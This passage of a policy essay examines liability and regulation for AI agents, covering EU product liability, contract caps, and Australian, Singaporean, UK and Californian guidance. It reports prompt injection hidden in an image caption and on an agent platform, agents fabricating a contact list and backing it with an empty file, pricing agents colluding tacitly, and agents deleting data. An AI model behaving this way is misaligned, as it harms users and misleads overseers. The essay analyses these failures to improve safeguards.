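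The instruction to delete everything might have come from an attacker who hid it in the caption of a downloaded picture. If the product was defective, the fact that a third party exploited a weakness doesn't reduce the companies' liability. They could reply that the public can't expect complete resistance to prompt injection when nobody knows how to achieve it. Most countries with published laws or drafts plan to keep the Directive's defence for defects that no one could have discovered at the time, but it wouldn't apply here because providers have known about prompt injection for years and warn users about it.

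When a parent approved the deletion, a court may reduce the compensation if the family was partly at fault. But foreseeable use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. People approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so a provider would struggle to argue that an inattentive click was unforeseeable.

### A flight in the wrong month

The same household agent now books non-refundable €640 tickets to Lisbon for 3 May instead of 3 April. The family loses almost as much as it paid the recovery firm, and the mistake may be just as clear, but the Directive gives the family no claim.

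| | Deleted photographs | Wrong flight |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a product? | Yes | Yes |
| What did the family lose? | Private data, and €900 to restore it | €640 |
| Does the Directive cover that loss? | Yes, at least the €900 | No |
| Can the provider's terms exclude the claim? | No | Sometimes, within consumer and contract law |

The Directive covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted private data, along with financial losses that result from one of these. It doesn't cover financial loss on its own ("pure economic loss") or privacy breaches, though data protection law gives a separate right to compensation for such breaches. A user whose agent overpays for groceries or gives out a home address therefore can't claim under the Directive.

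This distinction can produce strange results. If an agent deletes the family's only copy of a €640 digital travel voucher, the family could argue that it lost money through the destruction of private data, but it could not argue this if the agent spent the voucher on the wrong flight.

The exclusion exists because product liability protects people from dangerous products, while contract law deals with products that work badly. This division makes sense for a toaster that won't heat, but less sense for a shopping agent, which is most likely to harm its user by losing their money.

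The family could try a contract claim against Company A. EU rules on digital services would give the family remedies such as a repair or a price reduction on the subscription, but they leave damages for the flight to national law. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't apply to airline tickets. If the airline's own chatbot had given the wrong date, a negligent misrepresentation claim like Moffatt's would be more promising, because it can cover purely financial loss.

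### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under some conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did.

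It might have helped a little with the wrong flight, because it applied to any kind of loss that national law compensates. But a travel-booking agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the family wouldn't have got the disclosure, and they would still have had to show that Company A did something wrong.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also called the act sufficient for risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

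Neither argument deals with the family's €640. The Directive already covers a charger or software that burns down a kitchen. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine providers, but a fine doesn't reimburse the consumer. A new law would help consumers most if it covered financial loss, although much of the current debate concerns agents that broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

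### What providers' terms exclude

Where the law lets a contract decide who bears a loss, the provider has usually written that contract. Under the US terms of use in force in 2025, OpenAI supplied its services "as is", told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth, and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could therefore recover at most $240 for a $700 flight, and only after establishing that OpenAI was liable.

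Such a cap would not affect the claim for the photographs, because contracts cannot limit the Directive's protection. For the flight, a court may strike out the cap under EU law on unfair contract terms if it finds the clause too one-sided. The result would depend on the wording and the court, so few people would find it worth suing over €640.

### Strict liability, fault or contract?

The European Parliament and Council argue in the Directive's preamble that only liability without fault can fairly divide the risks of modern technology. An example shows why such liability is attractive. Suppose Company A's agent does a million tidying jobs a year and wrongly deletes photographs in 100 of them, costing the affected families €900 each. An extra check would cost the company €20,000 a year and reduce the wrongful deletions to 20.

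Under strict liability, Company A pays €90,000 without the check or €38,000 with it, including the cost of the check, so it installs the check. If liability depends on fault and courts work perfectly, it also installs the check, because skipping it would be careless. The company is then not at fault in the remaining 20 cases, so those families bear the total loss of €18,000. If only one family in ten can prove carelessness, skipping the check costs the company €9,000, and it has no financial reason to install the check.

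Strict liability has the same weakness if only one family in ten claims. Easier proof and group claims help, but many people won't go to court over €900. A refund process inside the product could help them more than a strong legal right they never use.

Critics of strict liability usually argue that it discourages innovation, especially by small companies. The Directive partly accepts this. It lets a larger company that uses a small software maker's component agree not to seek repayment from that maker. The injured family can still sue either of them. This is a sensible use of contract because two businesses, unlike a consumer clicking "I agree", can negotiate a price for the risk and buy insurance.

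A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect in a purchase. It is easy to tell whether photographs have been deleted, but a family may call a flight wrong because it leaves at 6 a.m. If providers had to pay for every disappointing choice, they would ask for more confirmations or refuse to book anything non-refundable, and careful users would bear the consequences of other users' carelessness. Fault-based liability avoids some of these problems, but few consumers could win the resulting argument about the provider's testing.

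For financial losses, I favour a narrow form of strict liability. The provider would pay, up to a fixed amount per errand, when its agent did not follow an instruction that the user had recorded clearly, such as a date or a maximum price. American Express's promise to cover errors by registered agents comes close to this, but it is voluntary and depends on the customer's card. A law could require the same of the agent's provider, whichever card the family used. The provider would then be liable for the 3 May booking if the family had asked for 3 April, but for the 6 a.m. departure only if they had told the agent not to book one.

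## What official guidance asks of multi-agent services

Liability rules determine who pays for an agent's mistake, such as booking the wrong month. Governments also publish guidance meant to prevent such mistakes or make them easier to correct. The most detailed guidance on agents that deal with other companies' agents is the Australian study *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute published in August 2026. Singapore and the UK have issued broader advice on AI agents, and California has passed a narrow law about reaching a human.

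### An order for 18 of something

In one of the Australian examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee by sending a supplier's agent a record that lists the item as coffee, the quantity as 18, and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the record as 18 crates for 3 July. Each agent follows its own company's conventions, and nothing prompts either one to request clarification.

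Reid and colleagues describe failures like this one as a chain. A risk factor (two companies using the same fields with different meanings) leads to a failure mode (a misunderstanding) and then to a consequence (the wrong delivery). Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the damage afterwards. Both rely on foundations such as shared records, and companies need tests to check that the controls work.

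The study also assigns each control to someone who can carry it out:

| Who acts | Before the order | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, for its own agents | Have a person approve large or irreversible orders | Check the log of what its agent received and how it interpreted it |
| The companies together, by contract | Define terms such as "delivery", and test their agents together | Use an agreed cancellation period and way of settling disputes |
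| Whoever runs the shared system | Make all agents use the same message format | Join the companies' signed records into one account |

Within a single company, one of the most valuable controls is the structured handoff, in which agents fill in a form instead of writing to each other freely. For example, a contractor asks an assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate message that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the agent would have detected two empty fields and requested the missing details. A field for the arrival date would also have helped the family going to Lisbon.

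The coffee order passes this check because every field is filled in. The two companies still have to agree on what the fields mean.

A business can also deal with another company's agent without realising it. A hotel may have tested its chatbot only with people, but when a guest sends an agent to negotiate a late check-in, the system includes an agent that the hotel doesn't control.

### Invented lists and rising prices

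Shared files can make a false statement look like a fact. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies evidently didn't prevent the error from spreading. Labelling each file with its creator and the evidence for its contents would have helped.

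Hostile text can spread in a similar way. The study cites a security assessment that found 506 prompt injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. One defence is to have an agent with no permissions read and paraphrase outside text before any other agent uses it.

Companies have good reasons to prevent these failures, which waste money or expose data. They have much less reason to prevent algorithmic collusion, in which sellers' agents learn to keep prices high. If several shops on a marketplace each tell an agent to maximise profit, the agents can learn that rivals match price cuts but also follow price rises, so prices climb without the agents exchanging messages. The study cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms simpler than today's agents.

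Here the shops gain at their customers' expense, so Reid and colleagues argue that the marketplace has to require the controls. It can also watch for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on the marketplace wanting lower prices, which it may not if it takes a percentage of each sale.

### Three other approaches

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework applies to organisations that build their own agents and to those that buy them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks at the start, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical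 controls, and enabling end users to take responsibility. Expecting users to take responsibility is reasonable only if they learn enough about an agent to do so. The experiments on approvals suggest that many users won't notice a problem even when asked to check.

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. It says they should test agents before using them, have someone with appropriate experience review the agents' work regularly, and fix problems quickly. For an agent that handles refunds, the reviewer should check that its decisions respect both the customer's legal rights and any longer returns period the shop has promised.

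The CMA's advice on deal-comparison services is especially relevant to shopping agents. A service that recommends the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. If an agent contacted only three restaurants, as many did in the Magentic Marketplace simulation, the service should tell the user that the search was narrow. The provider would also have to disclose any fee it earned from a recommended shop.

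California's law, AB 1609, is much narrower and more precise. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a customer who asks for a person during business hours must be able to get one. The business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After that, no single wait should exceed 15 minutes, and waits should total no more than an hour. The business also can't present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

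The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law covers only services that customers pay for, so someone who uses Muse for free probably has no right to reach a person at Meta. A subscriber with a dot has a better claim against OpenAI. But the definition excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option", and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is such a service.

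### Who can enforce the rules

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Australian study | No | None |
| Singapore's framework | No, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents | Only under other laws |
| UK guidance | No, but the consumer law it explains is | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly compensation for consumers |
| California's AB 1609 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one |

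RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) confirms that the UK guidance isn't legally binding, but a business that ignores it may break consumer law, which is. Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the CMA can directly fine businesses that break that law. For a company with $1 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $100 million. A first violation of the California law would cost the same company at most $5,000, though a thousand violations could cost almost $10 million. Customers can't sue under the California law themselves.

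The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies in the investigation, which began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the document demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

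The inquiry isn't specifically about teams of agents, and the FTC hasn't announced any finding. It could still matter to people who use multi-agent services, because the agency can compare a company's advertising with its internal records. If a provider called an agent secure while its own tests showed that planted instructions often worked, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

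### What the instruments ask for

The table marks what each instrument requires, advises or leaves out. Singapore's column follows the four main dimensions of its framework.

| Point | Australia | Singapore | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Advised: test the whole system, not just each agent | Advised, among technical controls | Advised: test, and improve the agent if necessary | Missing |
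| Limits on authority | Advised: narrow the permissions at each handoff | Advised: limit risks at the start | Missing | Missing |
| Human oversight | Advised: approval of high-stakes actions, and manageable workloads for reviewers | Advised: make humans accountable | Advised: regular review by an experienced person | Missing: nobody has to review the chatbot's work |
| Records | Advised: log the full chain, with signed records across companies | Not a main dimension | Missing, though a reviewer needs to see past exchanges | Missing |
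| Disclosure | Advised: let other companies verify who is behind an agent | Advised in part: enable users to take responsibility | Required: don't mislead. Advised: consider labelling the agent | Required if people are likely to be misled |
| Route to a human | Outside its main focus | Not a main dimension | Missing | Required of large businesses |
| Redress | Advised: dispute and cancellation terms between companies | Not a main dimension | Required: respect legal rights to refunds and cancellation | Missing: no new right to compensation |
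| Incident reporting | Identified as a gap | Not a main dimension | Missing | Missing |
| Minimum success rate | None | None imposed | None | None |
| Single place to complain | None | None imposed | None | None |

The lack of incident reporting makes the other rules harder to improve. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record dramatic failures, such as the deletions involving Replit and OpenClaw. Companies find subtler failures internally and have reputational reasons to keep quiet about them. The FTC can demand records of these failures from companies it investigates, but that does not replace routine reports that other providers could learn from.

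The last row matters most to the parent who lost $90 on a room that didn't exist. Under California's law, the parent could reach a person at the AI provider, the reseller and the hotel, if each company was large enough. But each representative could blame another company, and the law doesn't require any of them to have authority to give a refund. The UK guidance makes each business responsible for its own agents but doesn't specify which business should handle a complaint about all of them.

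The Australian proposal for agreed dispute procedures would help the companies divide the $90 among themselves. The parent would benefit more if the contract also named one company to refund the customer first and recover the money from the others later. European product liability law already works roughly like this for damaged property and data.

### Can anyone test compliance?

Much of this guidance is arguably too vague to test. The CMA tells businesses to check that an agent is "delivering the right results", but doesn't say how often the results must be right. Two shops could both test their agents, review samples and correct the problems they find, yet one shop's agent might get one refund in 50 wrong and the other's one in 5,000. The guidance gives them no way to tell whether either error rate is acceptable. Reid and colleagues leave each company to choose controls from a list according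 to its risks and costs.

One reason is that the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure could do. Measuring the rate would also be difficult, because the number of situations to test grows very quickly as agents are added. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between what companies can test beforehand and what happens in real use.

These difficulties are smaller if each type of errand has its own standard. A regulator could also set a standard for the checks instead of the agent. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the actions that human reviewers approve and counting how many they catch. If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and reviewers who see every refund catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they will still approve about four wrong refunds in every 1,000. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, but a regulator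 would still learn much more from it than from a company's statement that it keeps "a human in the loop".

California's waiting-time rule is precise and easy to check, but it covers only how quickly a person answers, not whether the problem gets solved. The rule still allows some flexibility, because a business meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance.

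### The burden on businesses

Business groups raised the opposite objection to the California bill. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a coalition called the requirements onerous and warned that they could raise prices and reduce service quality. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version that would have required a human within five minutes, a limit legislators later raised to 15 minutes.

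The supporters' evidence suggests that customers may still find the wait too long. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only about 13% of all respondents would have waited 11 minutes or more. Software suppliers are making the change easier. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

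The revenue threshold exempts small firms from the California law, so their customers have no right to reach a person. The UK guidance has no such threshold, but small firms can follow much of it. A guesthouse whose agent handles 20 refund requests a week could check every decision in 40 minutes, at two minutes each. Testing the model behind the agent would be much harder, yet the guesthouse remains responsible if the supplier hasn't tested it properly.

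The Australian controls that apply between companies would be the heaviest burden. A guesthouse can't organise joint tests or build a shared log with every AI provider whose users might want a room. A booking platform could do both once for thousands of small hotels, and Reid and colleagues' framework allows a marketplace to set the terms and run the infrastructure. The platform would then be a sensible first place for guests to complain, provided its terms required it to deal with complaints instead of sending guests to the hotel.
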